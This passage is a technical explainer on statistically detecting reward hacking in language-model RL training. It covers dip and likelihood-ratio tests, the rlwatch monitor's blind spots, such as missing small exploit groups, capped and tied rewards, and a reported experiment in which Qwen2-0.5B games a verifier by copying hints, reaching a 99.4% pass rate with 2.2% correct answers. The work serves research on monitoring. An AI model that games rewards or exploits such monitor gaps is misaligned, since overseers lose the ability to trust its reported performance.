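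A second peak can also be far too small to detect. At d = 4 and a 5% share, the distribution has a second peak, but its dip is only about 0.0005, about seventy times smaller than the cut-off for 200 samples.

These figures assume that the rewards of exploiting and honest samples are equally spread. If the exploits' rewards vary less, a second peak appears at a smaller separation. According to a table by Schilling and colleagues, if exploits make up 30% of samples and their standard deviation is half that of honest samples, a separation of about 1.4 times the honest samples' standard deviation is enough.

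Training can make a second peak appear and then disappear. Under the ideal formula for optimisation with a KL penalty, the share of exploiting samples rises while d stays fixed. At d = 3, the reward distribution has two peaks only while that share is between about 19% and 81%, so a policy that exploits on 95% of its samples would produce a single peak again. At d = 2, the distribution has one peak at every share.

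### The heights of men and women

Schilling and colleagues used survey data on Americans in their twenties to show that the combined heights of men and women have one peak, although textbooks often use human height as an example of a distribution with two. Men averaged 69.3 inches and women 64.1, with standard deviations of 2.92 and 2.75. The gap of 5.2 inches is about 1.8 standard deviations, and for most mixes of men and women, a second peak would need a gap of at least 6.1 inches. Even so, guessing someone's sex from their height alone would be right about 82% of the time.

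Photographs of students lined up by height nevertheless seem to show two peaks. Schilling and colleagues attribute this partly to chance and partly to rounding. In one class, far more men reported being exactly six feet tall than chance could explain, and some had probably rounded up by an inch or two. The earliest photograph they found, published in 1914, also has two peaks, although all 175 students in it are men.

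### Two peaks without exploitation

Rewards can have two real peaks even when no sample is exploiting the reward, most often, probably, because some honest samples succeed and others fail. If failures follow N(0,1), successes follow N(4,1) and half of the samples succeed, the dip is about 0.046, which is above the cut-off for 200 samples. A policy that starts out failing nearly every task and gradually learns to solve them would pass through this stage, so successful training could itself produce a second peak. Mixing easy and hard prompts can also produce two peaks. Faria and Smith found two peaks even within single prompts, in a policy that had never been through reinforcement learning.

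Tied scores cause a different problem, because the dip test assumes a continuous scale, on which two samples almost never have exactly the same reward. MIT proves that the dip is always at least half the share of samples with the second most common value. With pass/fail rewards, that is half the share of the rarer outcome. For 200 samples, the test is therefore significant whenever the pass rate is between about 7.5% and 92.5%, whether or not any sample exploits the reward.

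The same thing happens on scales with more values. In an earlier example, 100 samples earned whole-number rewards from 1 to 5, with counts of 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10. These rewards have one peak. But the second most common value has a 20% share, so the dip is at least 0.10, which is larger than the largest dip in the R Project's simulations of 100 uniform values, 0.077.

An analyst can fix this for the five-point scale by adding a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5 to each reward, which spreads out the ties and leaves a single peak at 3. But the same fix makes the test useless for pass/fail rewards, because it turns the two values into adjoining blocks, which have only one peak whatever their heights.

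### A monitor that looks for a second peak

rlwatch is a Python library that tracks training statistics and sends its users alerts. Its launch post says that rlwatch "catches" reward hacking through a sudden rise in reward variance or a two-peaked reward distribution. The documentation page, rlwatch's *Reward hacking proxy*, gives the default settings:

- The peak check collects up to 200 individual rewards, runs a dip test at every step, and issues a warning when the p-value is below 0.05.
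- The variance check measures a baseline over the first 20 steps after the warm-up, then issues a warning when the variance exceeds three times the baseline and a critical alert when it exceeds six times.
- Both checks ignore the first 50 steps of training.

According to the page, the peak check works only if the user supplies individual rewards, not just their standard deviation. It uses the real dip test only if a separate package is installed. Otherwise it uses an approximation that the page describes as unreliable in borderline cases. The page calls the variance check the primary signal and the peak check complementary, and it advises users to read what the model wrote after an alert.

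That advice is sound, because an alarm from the peak check is weak evidence of exploitation. With pass/fail rewards, an alarm means only that the pass rate is neither very low nor very high. The page suggests a higher variance threshold for 0/1 rewards but gives no similar warning about the dip test. With continuous rewards, an alarm is decent evidence of two peaks, but the peaks could separate successes from failures, or easy prompts from hard ones. The user would have to read outputs from both peaks to find out. An alarm is more informative if the same prompts gave a single peak earlier in training, although the policy may just have learned to solve some of them.

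### False alarms from repeated tests

Running the test at every step adds false alarms. Suppose each step supplies 200 new rewards and training lasts 1,000 steps. After the warm-up, rlwatch runs 950 tests. If the rewards were spread evenly over a range, as in the reference distribution, about 48 of these tests would be significant by chance. The user would see fewer alerts because, according to rlwatch's *Detectors* page, the same warning can't repeat within 100 steps. But at least one false alarm would be almost certain. False alarms are much rarer when the rewards have a distinct peak.

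The standard correction is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, as Azizyan and colleagues do when they test many features at once. For 950 tests, the level would drop from 0.05 to about 0.00005. For a stricter test, rlwatch's suggested levels are 0.01 and 0.001. Neither approach would solve the problem of tied scores. At a level of 0.001, the cut-off for 200 samples rises only to about 0.050, and pass/fail rewards would still trigger the alarm at any pass rate from 10% to 90%.

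### What silence means

If honest rewards have one peak, a group of exploits can raise the dip to at most about half the group's share of the samples. Ten exploits in a buffer of 200 would raise it to 0.025 at most, which is below the cut-off of 0.037. The peak check would therefore usually miss them, even if each had a reward a thousand times that of any honest sample. The variance check or a simple threshold would catch exploits that extreme.

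Neither check is likely to catch exploits with moderately higher rewards. In the running example, the variance of all rewards is 1 + w(1 − w)d². At d = 2, the variance is highest when half of the samples are exploits, and even then it is only 2, which is less than three times the baseline. The distribution also has only one peak, whatever share of the samples are exploits.

Timing can also be a problem, because rlwatch measures its baseline variance between steps 51 and 70, when a model might already be exploiting the reward. In *Steering RL Training*, an experiment on ways to prevent reward hacking, a Qwen model learned to hack within about 80 to 100 steps in every observed run. Exploits in the baseline would make a later rise in variance look smaller than it was.

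rlwatch has another check for slow exploitation, which rlwatch's *Reward mean drift* page says the variance check misses. It issues a warning when the average reward moves in the same direction for 50 steps in a row and changes by more than 0.1 in total. Batch averages fluctuate, so even a steadily improving reward would rarely go up 50 times in a row unless the user smoothed it first. With smoothing, the check would also respond to ordinary learning, since successful training raises the average reward too.

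## Is a likelihood-ratio test a better guide than a search for peaks?

A likelihood-ratio test compares how well one normal curve and two normal curves fit the rewards. It can detect a small group of exploits that makes the distribution lopsided or stretches its upper tail without forming a second peak. This makes it much more sensitive than a multimodality test, but the usual critical values do not apply to it, and it can favor two curves even when there are no exploits if the rewards are not normally distributed.

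The test statistic is

λ = 2 × (best log-likelihood with two components − best log-likelihood with one).

For the eight rewards in the EM example, with every standard deviation fixed at 1, the best single normal curve has a mean of 1 and a log-likelihood of −15.85. Repeated EM passes raise the two-component fit's log-likelihood to about −13.80, so λ is about 4.1.

Two components always fit at least as well as one, so λ is never negative, and the analyst needs to know how large it gets by chance. Samuel Wilks showed in 1938 that, for most models, λ follows a chi-square distribution when the simpler model is true and the sample is large. The degrees of freedom equal the number of extra parameters. Applying this rule here gives two possible cut-offs, and neither is right, even for large samples. Counting the exploiting share w and the second mean as extra parameters gives two degrees of freedom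 and a 5% cut-off of 5.99, so a λ of 4.1 is not significant. But setting d = 0 is enough to turn two components into one, which suggests one degree of freedom and a cut-off of 3.84, so the same λ is significant.

### Why the chi-square distribution does not apply

Wilks's theorem requires the estimates to settle on a single point when the simpler model is true. A mixture has no such point, because its two components reduce to one if the share w is 0, whatever the separation d, and also if d is 0, whatever the value of w. When no samples exploit the reward, the data therefore contain no information about at least one of the two parameters.

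The share w also cannot go below zero. Suppose the analyst knows d and estimates only w. With purely honest rewards, chance makes the upper tail slightly too heavy about half the time and slightly too light otherwise. When it is too light, the best estimate of w is 0 and λ is also 0. The correct 5% cut-off for λ is then 2.71.

When d is unknown, the fit effectively tries every separation and keeps the one that fits best. Results for similar separations are strongly correlated, but results for separations three units apart are nearly independent, so a wider search makes a large λ more likely to arise by chance. John Hartigan showed in 1985 that an approximation to λ tends to infinity as the sample grows, even if every reward comes from N(0,1). He conjectured that λ also tends to infinity, at the rate of ln ln n. *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models* (Shi and Drton, 2024) reports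 that later work confirmed both the divergence and the rate, and that Liu and Shao completed the proof in 2004.

Liu and Shao also found the limiting distribution for testing N(0,1) against the mixture in the running example. It gives a 5% cut-off of

ln ln n − ln(2π²) − 2 ln ln(1/0.95) = ln ln n + 2.96.

| Samples | 5% cut-off for λ |
|---|---|
| 200 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 5.2 |
| 1 million | 5.6 |
| 1 billion | 6.0 |

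The divergence matters more in theory than in practice, because the cut-off reaches the chi-square value of 5.99 only at about a billion samples. With 10,000 samples, the formula implies a false-alarm rate of about 10% for a cut-off of 3.84 and about 3% for 5.99. These are large-sample approximations, so simulation is safer for a small batch.

Searching over separations also somewhat reduces the test's power. Shi and Drton cite a result by Hall and Stewart for components that are very close together. The test reliably detects the second group only if wd exceeds √((ln ln n)/n), whereas most tests can detect effects of about 1/√n. For 10,000 samples, the first threshold is about 1.5 times the second.

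### What changes when the spread is unknown

Moving two equal normal curves slightly apart has almost the same effect as widening one. If the standard deviation is unknown, a single curve can therefore widen to fit much of the spread that would otherwise be evidence for a second group. For the eight rewards, a single normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.46 has a log-likelihood of −14.37. Even when the two-component fit can also adjust its shared standard deviation, λ is only about 2. Half of the original evidence for a second group came from assuming that the standard deviation was 1.

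If each component can have its own variance, one component can shrink onto a single reward and make λ infinite, so the analyst must set a minimum variance. Shi and Drton report simulations by Feng and McCulloch in which the distribution of λ depended on that minimum. It lay between the chi-square distributions with four and five degrees of freedom when the minimum was 10⁻⁶, and between those with five and six when it was 10⁻¹⁰.

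Chen and Li also point out that if one component's variance is more than twice the other's, the ratio h/g has infinite variance under the null hypothesis, so the standard large-sample calculations fail. This would apply if exploit rewards had a standard deviation more than 1.41 times that of honest rewards.

Before there was a solid theory, statisticians recommended conflicting cut-offs based on simulations. Chen and Li computed λ = 15.27 for the ages at which 152 men developed schizophrenia. Following one recommendation, to use four degrees of freedom, gives a p-value of 0.4%, while following another, to use six, gives 1.8%.

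### Simulating the null distribution

The simplest repair is to simulate how λ behaves when there is only one component. Celeux, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Robert (2018), in *Model Selection for Mixture Models*, describe the parametric bootstrap that Geoffrey McLachlan proposed in 1987. For one component against two, it works as follows:

1. Fit one normal curve and two normal curves to the real rewards, and compute λ.
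2. Draw many artificial batches of the same size from the fitted single curve.
3. Fit both models to each artificial batch and compute its λ.
4. Reject the single component at the 5% level if the real λ is larger than 95% of the artificial ones.

Celeux and colleagues warn that the method is biased, because step 2 uses estimated parameters instead of the true ones. A second round of simulation inside the first can correct this but takes a lot of computing. But the bias should not matter when testing one normal against two. Shifting or stretching all the rewards changes both log-likelihoods by the same amount, so λ has the same distribution for every normal curve, provided that any minimum width scales with the data. It becomes a concern when the null hypothesis is itself a mixture, such as honest failures and honest successes, and the analyst tests for a third group.

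*Testing the Order of Multivariate Normal Mixture Models* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2019) proves that the bootstrap works in large samples for normal mixtures, including tests of two components against three. This contradicts the statement in *Universal Inference* (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2019) that nobody has proved the bootstrap valid for mixtures.

Simulation can be useful even when the large-sample distribution is known. Chen and Li checked an earlier analysis of 150 bean plants, which had used a three-component model with fixed shares and the correct limiting distribution. In their simulations, the test, nominally at the 5% level, gave false alarms 8.8% of the time.

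### The EM test

Chen and Li designed a test that has a simple limiting distribution and so needs no simulation. It avoids the troublesome parts of the parameter space by starting from a few fixed shares and running EM only briefly:

1. Fix the share at 0.1 and find the best means and standard deviation. Repeat with shares of 0.3 and 0.5.
2. From each starting point, run one EM pass, which can also change the share.
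3. Compare each result with the best single normal curve by doubling the difference in log-likelihood. The log-likelihoods include penalties for shares near 0 or 1 and for standard deviations that are too small.
4. Use the largest of the three values as the test statistic.

If both components have the same unknown standard deviation, the limiting distribution follows from the moments of the data. With a share of one half, a slightly separated mixture can match the mean, variance and symmetry of a normal curve, but it is always flatter. Only unusually flat data count as evidence for it, so this piece of the statistic is zero half the time. With any other share, the mixture is skewed, and data skewed in either direction count as evidence, so this piece has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The final statistic is the larger of these two independent pieces, after an adjustment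 for the penalty, and its 5% cut-off is about 3.9.

If the standard deviations can differ, the test statistic's limiting distribution is chi-square with two degrees of freedom, and the 5% cut-off is 5.99. In simulations with 100 single-component samples, the nominal 5% test gave false alarms 5.1% of the time when it assumed equal standard deviations and 5.4% when it allowed them to differ.

Chen and Li also measured how often the equal-spread version detects a real second component. They compared it with the ordinary likelihood-ratio test, using simulated cut-offs for both. Every component in the table has a standard deviation of 1, and the batch size is 200.

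| Share of smaller group | Separation | EM test | Ordinary likelihood-ratio test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.35 | 85% | 79% |
| 25% | 2.3 | 85% | 83% |
| 10% | 2.6 | 86% | 90% |
| 5% | 3.1 | 83% | 90% |

The last three mixtures have only one peak, so a multimodality test has nothing to detect. The last row is a batch of 200 samples with ten exploits. rlwatch's peak check would usually miss them, but the likelihood-ratio test would detect a second component nine times out of ten.

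The EM test has less power to detect small groups because its starting shares and penalty favour balanced mixtures. Chen and Li suggest starting from shares between 1% and 10% if the second group is probably rare. With 100 samples and a 5% share, this brought the power to 73%, compared with 75% for a closely related likelihood-ratio test.

A likelihood-ratio test can detect groups with the same average, which a search for peaks would miss. In the schizophrenia data, the version of the test that allows unequal standard deviations gave a p-value of 0.1%, although the fitted groups had nearly the same centre on a logarithmic scale and one was much more spread out than the other. But a single distribution with heavy tails would look much the same, and the test cannot tell the two apart.

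### Testing on held-out rewards

Wasserman and colleagues' split likelihood-ratio test guarantees a limit on the false-positive rate at any sample size. The analyst randomly splits the rewards into two halves, fits two components to the first half and one component to the second, then computes the likelihood of the second half under both fits. At the 5% level, the test rejects a single component if the two-component likelihood is more than 20 times the one-component likelihood.

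The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the rewards really come from a single normal density p₀, and let q be the mixture fitted to the first half. The second half played no part in choosing q, so for each reward in it, the expected value of q/p₀ is

∫ (q(r)/p₀(r)) p₀(r) dr = ∫ q(r) dr = 1.

The rewards are independent, so the expected value of the whole likelihood ratio is also 1. A non-negative quantity with an average of 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding 20. The analyst doesn't know p₀, so they use the single normal curve that best fits the second half. That curve fits at least as well as p₀, so using it can't make the ratio larger.

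The guarantee makes the test conservative. Wasserman and colleagues simulated equal mixtures with 200 observations and a nominal level of 10%. The false-alarm rate was near zero, and power was reasonable only when the separation exceeded about 2. The bootstrap test had higher power, partly because it uses all the data for both steps.

In the running example, with d = 2 and a 5% share, the split test needs about 920 samples, half for fitting and half held out. The true mixture's log-likelihood is higher than that of the best single normal curve by an average of 0.0065 per sample. A likelihood ratio of 20 requires a total gain of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 460 held-out samples. Errors in the fitted mixture would raise the number needed.

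Shi and Drton studied the size of this loss when honest rewards follow N(0,1). They proved that the split test can detect a second group at the same rate as the ordinary test, √(ln ln n/n), up to a constant. With an even split, the constant is √2, so the split test needs about twice as many samples. They also found that when all rewards are honest, twice the logarithm of the ratio is approximately normal, with mean −ln ln n and variance 4 ln ln n. For 10,000 samples, this implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.3% at a ratio of 20. A cut-off of about 3.8 would raise the rate to roughly 5%, but it would rely on the approximation instead of the guarantee.

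The test can be improved without losing its guarantee. Wasserman and colleagues swap the two halves, repeat the calculation and average the two ratios, so the result depends less on how the data were split. *Universal inference for variance components* (2025) describes a randomised version that multiplies the cut-off of 20 by a random number between 0 and 1. A ratio of 8 would then be significant 40% of the time. This version is more powerful, but two analysts with the same data and ratio could reach opposite conclusions, which is awkward if the result decides whether to stop a training run.

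The split test also has a sequential version, which could help with monitoring. The analyst fits the mixture to past rewards, evaluates it on new ones and keeps a running ratio. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 5%, however many times the analyst checks. But this guarantee assumes that honest rewards keep the same normal distribution, and that distribution would change while the policy is learning.

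### When honest rewards are not normal

All of these methods test whether the rewards follow a single normal distribution. If honest rewards have some other shape, even a perfectly calibrated test will reject the null hypothesis, and the analyst may mistake the result for evidence of exploitation.

Suppose every sample is honest and the rewards follow a gamma distribution with a skewness of 0.5, which has one peak and a slightly longer upper tail. A mixture of two normal curves with an exploiting share of 13% and a separation of 2.3 has exactly the same mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are). An analyst could therefore easily report a substantial group of exploits when there are none.

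More data would make this error more likely. The best single normal curve falls short of the gamma curve by an average of 0.021 in log-likelihood per sample. If two normal curves could match the gamma curve perfectly, λ would be about 42 for 1,000 samples. The match can't be perfect, but closing even a quarter of this gap would put λ well above the cut-off of 5.99. The split test has the same weakness, because its guarantee covers only rewards that come from one normal distribution.

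A cap on the reward misleads the test more than skewness does. If several honest kernels reach the cap in Liu and colleagues' speedup reward, a narrow second component centered on those tied rewards can greatly improve the fit. Pass/fail rewards are an extreme case, with one narrow component fitted to each value.

The two kinds of test can disagree substantially on real data. Clifton and colleagues studied 23 data sets on animal ornaments. Two or more normal components fitted better than one in 13 of them, but peak tests rejected a single peak in only seven. To compare the mixtures, they used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes each extra parameter instead of computing a p-value. They warn that BIC tends to give false positives when a single group has a skewed distribution.

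The number of components could also depend on the scale of measurement. For the durations of 80 fiddler crab fights, BIC favoured four components on the original scale but one after Clifton and colleagues took logarithms. For the darkness of 442 lions' manes, it favoured one component on the original scale and two on the logarithmic scale. The dip test's p-values also changed, but no data set crossed the threshold for significance in either direction. An analyst of kernel speedups would also have to choose between raw speedups and their logarithms, and could get a different number of groups from each.

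Even when a second group exists, the fit can place extra components around it. Celeux and colleagues fitted mixtures to measurements of enzyme activity and found that a fourth component might only describe the skewness of one large cluster. They also note that BIC often selects too many components on real data, sometimes the largest number considered. *Mixture Models in Astronomy* (Kuhn and Feigelson, 2017) describes a similar problem with maps of young stars. A star cluster has a denser core and wider edges than a normal distribution, so the fit tends to place several normal components around the same centre.

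### Evidence from star clusters

Astronomers have used both kinds of test to check whether globular clusters, which are dense balls of old stars, form two groups according to metallicity, the proportion of elements heavier than helium. *Modeling the Metallicity Distribution of Globular Clusters* (Muratov and Gnedin, 2010) applied both to a simulated population of clusters. The mixture test rejected a single normal distribution at a level better than 0.1%. The dip test gave only 99% confidence that the distribution had more than one peak, and 90% for the real clusters in the Milky Way.

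Muratov and Gnedin noted that the mixture test is sensitive to the assumption of normal components, and they did not treat the smaller p-value as stronger evidence of two peaks. *The SLUGGS Survey* (2012) reports that they took an improved fit with two normal curves to test whether the data are normal, rather than whether there are two peaks. They recommended also checking the distance between the fitted peaks and the kurtosis of the sample.

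These checks work for two groups of similar size but not for rare exploits. Two large, well-separated groups make a distribution flatter than a normal curve and so give it negative excess kurtosis. With equal spreads, the excess kurtosis turns positive when the smaller group makes up less than about 21% of the samples. An analyst who required a negative value would therefore dismiss exploits that made up 5% of the samples, however far their rewards were from the honest ones.

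### Replacing the normal null hypothesis

Rewards from an environment without the loophole are a better reference than a normal curve. The analyst can draw many batches from these clean rewards, compute λ for each, and use the 95th percentile as the cut-off. If rewards are skewed even without exploitation, λ will be large in the clean batches too, and only a training value above the cut-off will count as evidence.

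This reduces the test's power. In the gamma example with 1,000 samples, the cut-off could rise from about 6 to around 40 or more, and the test would detect a group of exploits only if the group raised λ above that. The test would miss many groups that it could detect if honest rewards were normal.

The analyst can avoid this loss by estimating the honest density g from the clean rewards and testing g alone against a mixture of g and a second component. In the running example, knowing that honest rewards follow N(0,1) raises the average gain in log-likelihood from 0.0065 to 0.0195 per sample. Reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 then takes about 150 samples instead of 460.

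Any error in g looks like a second group. If honest rewards in training average 0.05 standard deviations higher than in the clean environment, the difference is five standard errors with 10,000 samples. A slightly different mix of prompts could cause this shift, as could a policy that exploits mainly on hard tasks.

Without a clean environment, the analyst could let each group's distribution take a more flexible shape. In *Estimating the Number of Components in Panel Data Finite Mixture Regression Models*, Hao and Kasahara (2025) model each group as a mixture of several normal curves, which can describe skewed or heavy-tailed groups. But their method relies on repeated measurements of each unit. With only one reward per sample, it would be unclear which normal curves belonged to which group.

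A flexible null hypothesis can also hide the exploits. Suppose the analyst models honest rewards as a mixture of two normal curves, one for failures and one for successes, and tests for a third. If honest rewards form only one normal group, the second honest component can fit the exploits instead. The test would then not reject two components in favor of three.

### How the two kinds of test compare

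The next table compares the dip test with an ordinary likelihood-ratio test of one normal component against two, using simulated cut-offs. The detection rates for the likelihood-ratio test come from Chen and Li's simulations.

| | Dip test | Likelihood-ratio test |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | Rewards have one peak | Rewards follow one normal distribution |
| Main assumptions | Continuous scores | Continuous scores and normal components |
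| Equal shares, d = 2.35, 200 samples | Rarely significant | Significant 79% of the time |
| 5% share, d = 3.1, 200 samples | No second peak to detect | Significant 90% of the time |
| 5% share, d = 2, 1,000 samples | No second peak to detect | λ averages about 13, against a cut-off near 6 |
| Typical false alarm for exploitation | Honest successes and failures form two peaks | Honest rewards are skewed, capped or heavy-tailed, or form two groups |

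For detecting rare exploits, the likelihood-ratio test is clearly better if honest rewards are known to be close to normal, or if the analyst has clean rewards for comparison. The dip test would miss nearly all the cases in the table. If neither condition holds, a significant result from the likelihood-ratio test is very weak evidence of exploits, because hardly any real reward distribution is exactly normal and the test will detect the difference in a large enough batch.

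A significant dip test is more informative about the shape of the rewards than a significant likelihood-ratio test, because skewness alone does not produce a significant dip result. But neither test can show that the second group consists of exploits rather than honest successes.

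## What can be recovered when exploiting and honest samples earn the same reward?

If exploiting samples have exactly the same reward distribution as honest ones, g and h are the same curve, and the mixture formula reduces to

f(r) = (1 − w)g(r) + wg(r) = g(r).

The exploiting share w has dropped out. A batch with no exploits and a batch with 90% exploits would have the same distribution of rewards, so nobody could estimate w from them. The membership probability is

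wg(r)/f(r) = w

at every reward. An analyst who learned from another source that 5% of samples are exploits could say only that each sample has a 5% chance of being one, however large the batch.

### Pass/fail rewards

Exact ties are routine when a verifier returns only pass or fail. Suppose 60% of samples are honest passes, 20% are exploiting passes and 20% are failures. Failures are always honest, so the reward clears one sample in five. Every passing sample has the same membership probability:

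0.2/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.25.

A passing sample has a one-quarter chance of being an exploit. Because this is below one half, the rule with the fewest errors flags nothing and misses every exploit. Flagging every passing sample would catch every exploit, but three quarters of the flagged samples would be honest.

Even the 0.25 figure can't be estimated from the rewards alone. From the rewards, we know only that 80% of samples pass, so anywhere from 0 to 80% of all samples could be exploits. Auditing 100 randomly chosen passes would estimate the share of passes that are exploits, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. But each unaudited pass would still have about a 25% chance of being an exploit.

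Running several tests on each sample can help, unless both groups pass all of them. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) shows that a binomial mixture of G groups has only one possible split if and only if each sample takes at least 2G − 1 tests, so two groups need three tests. The chapter illustrates this with simulated groups whose pass rates are 27% and 82%. With 250 samples of two tests each, many different pairs of pass rates fitted the data about equally well. The estimates gathered around the true rates when the same total number of results came from 100 samples of five tests each.

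### Caps and rounding

A cap on the reward gives the same score to samples that an uncapped reward would separate. In the running example, with d = 2 and an exploiting share of 5%, the membership probability rises from 0.28 at a reward of 2 to 0.74 at 3 and 0.96 at 4. With a cap at 2, every sample that reached the cap would have the same probability, 0.54. The best rule would then make about 47 errors per 1,000 samples, compared with 40.5 without the cap and 50 from flagging nothing.

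How well a reward cap hides exploits depends on how many honest samples also reach it. In *AMDKernelVault*, the speed part of the reward is 0.375 × (log₂ s)², where s is the speedup, capped at 1.5, so every speedup of four times or more earns the same speed reward. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes an early training run in which 82 of 250 generated programs hid work from the timer, producing an apparent overall speedup of 18 times. Under the AMDKernelVault formula, the cap would cut the speed reward for an 18-fold speedup from about 6.5 to 1.5.

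Typical speedups in AMDKernelVault's training are well below the cap, so a sample that reaches the cap is suspicious. Suppose 5% of samples are exploits and all of them reach the cap. If 1% of honest samples also reach it, a capped sample has an 84% chance of being an exploit. That chance falls to 21% if 20% of honest samples reach it.

Scores from a language-model judge can be coarse even on a fine scale. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), one judge gave 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9, and half of the pairs compared within a checkpoint were tied. When the same judge ranked descriptions instead of scoring them, only 2.7% of pairs were tied. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that a rating from 0 to 10 produced fewer ties than a true/false verdict in all eight settings tested. Fewer ties help recover exploiting samples only if the finer scores are related to exploitation,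 and a judge fooled by an exploit may give it a precise high score.

Rescaling the scores doesn't help either. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that under one similarity measure, responses with one mistake and responses with ten can both score above 0.9. Its method spreads such scores out before training, which gives the policy a stronger signal. But a rescaling that keeps different scores different leaves h/g, and therefore the membership probabilities, unchanged for each sample. If a judge gives every response to a problem the same score, rescaling cannot separate them. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that including such a score in a reward based on running the code does not change how the reward ranks the responses.

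### Equal averages with different spreads

Honest and exploiting samples with the same average reward can still differ in the spread of their rewards. Suppose both groups have normally distributed rewards with mean 0, the standard deviation is 1 for honest samples and 1.5 for exploits, and 20% of samples are exploits. The probability that a sample is an exploit is then 0.14 at a reward of 0, 0.34 at 2 or −2, and 0.67 at 3 or −3. The rule that misclassifies the fewest samples flags rewards more than about 2.5 from the average in either direction. About two thirds of the samples it flags are exploits, but it finds only 9% of all exploits.

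Converting these scores to pass or fail, with a pass mark of 0, would remove even this information. Half of each group would pass, so every passing sample would have the same 20% chance of being an exploit. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (2026) describes the same problem during training, where every verdict matches that of a benign run if hacking only stretches or squeezes scores around the pass mark.

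Adding a third grade can help. If the judge gave a higher grade to scores above 2, a sample with that grade would have a 50% chance of being an exploit.

### When training favours exploits that earn no extra reward

Under the ideal formula for training with a KL penalty, two responses to a prompt that earn the same reward have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor, so exploits would not become more common among the passing responses to that prompt. But real training adjusts a network's parameters, and an adjustment that makes one response more likely also changes the probability of others. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) worked out when this favours exploits. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means training on automatic checks.

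Responses fall into three groups: correct responses (G), wrong responses that the verifier accepts (hacks, H), and rejected responses (N). The verifier never changes and never rejects a correct response. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response and q the share of accepted responses that are hacks. In the pass/fail example, p is 0.8 and q is 0.25, so the exploiting share of all responses, w, is pq = 0.2. Training follows the exact gradient of p, with no sampling noise.

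For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability. This is the direction of parameter change that makes the group more common fastest. The odds of a hack among accepted responses are p_H/p_G, where p_H and p_G are the probabilities of a hack and a correct response. The logarithm of these odds changes at the rate

(s_H − s_G) · ∇p,

and the gradient of p can be written as

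∇p = p(1 − p)[(s_G − s_N) + q(s_H − s_G)].

Combining the two gives Proposition 3.2 of the paper. The hacked share grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

Moya and colleagues call the term (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) leakage. Leakage is positive when favouring correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. They call q‖s_H − s_G‖² hack bias. Hack bias is never negative, and for given gradients it grows with the hacked share, because hacks then contribute more to the reward gradient.

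In the simplest case, the policy has one response in each group and a separate parameter for each response. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows only if hacks already outnumber correct responses. With 60% correct responses and 20% hacks, the hacked share would shrink.

Moya and colleagues also simulated a small policy whose responses shared parameters. The verifier initially accepted two thirds of responses. The table shows the two terms at the start and what happened to correctness, the probability of a correct response.

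| Initial hacked share | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Rose |
| 30% | −1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 50% | −1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Fell |

The pass rate rose in all three cases. With an initial hacked share of 30%, correctness rose at first even though the hacked share was growing, because the verifier was accepting more responses overall. Correctness fell once the shift toward hacks outweighed that gain.

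The condition applies only to the current policy, since the gradients change during training. An analyst also can't use it to find hacks, because computing s_H and s_G requires already knowing which responses are hacks.

### Two labellings, one training record

Moya and colleagues prove that a record of every prompt, response, verdict, parameter, probability and gradient from training is not enough to determine whether hacks exist if the verdicts are its only information about correctness (Proposition 4.1).

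The proof compares two training runs that use the same random choices: one in which every accepted response is correct, and one in which some accepted responses are hacks. Training never uses the true labels, so both runs start from the same policy, sample the same response, receive the same verdict and make the same update. The same is true at every later step, so the two records are identical. Any monitor that reads only the record must therefore raise an alarm in both runs or in neither, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

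Even if we know that some accepted responses are hacks, we cannot reliably tell which ones (Proposition 4.2). If a labelling includes both correct responses and hacks, swapping the two labels on every accepted response leaves the record unchanged. In the pass/fail example, the 60% of samples that were correct become hacks, and the 20% that were hacks become correct. Because the record is the same, a monitor gives the same answer for any accepted response under both labellings, and that answer is wrong under one of them. Its chance of error is therefore at least one half under at least one labelling.

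If an analyst knew that 25% of accepted responses were hacks, they could rule out the swapped labelling, in which 75% are hacks. But the hacks could still be any set of accepted responses that makes up a quarter of their total probability.

The same swap limits attempts to control hacking (Proposition 4.3). An update that makes hacks rarer under one labelling makes correct responses rarer under the other, so no method that uses only the record can guarantee fewer hacks without risking fewer correct responses.

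Like mixture models fitted to rewards, methods that read the responses or the model's internals face these limits, unless someone supplies knowledge about what a correct response looks like.

### A 99% pass rate with 2% correct

Moya and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. Each prompt gave six digits and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair, so the correct answer had twelve digits. The verifier checked only the last two. The prompt also contained a hint with the correct last two digits and at least one error in the other ten, so copying the hint was a hack.

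The model first learned from a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and wrong answers that the verifier would reject, then went through 20 rounds of reinforcement learning. On test prompts, the pass rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%, so someone who saw only the rewards could easily have concluded that the model had mastered the task. The pass rate rose and correctness fell in all five repetitions.

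The researchers then added audits during training, checking the correctness of each accepted response with a fixed probability. They used the results to estimate which parameter changes would make hacks more common, and moved the parameters in the opposite direction. One version, which they call projected audit correction, also removed any part of the change that would have affected the pass rate. With the pass rate held steady, a fall in hacks must come with an equal rise in correct responses.

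| Training | Accepted responses audited | Pass rate | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | None | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| No correction | None | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | 25% | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Projected correction | 100% | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
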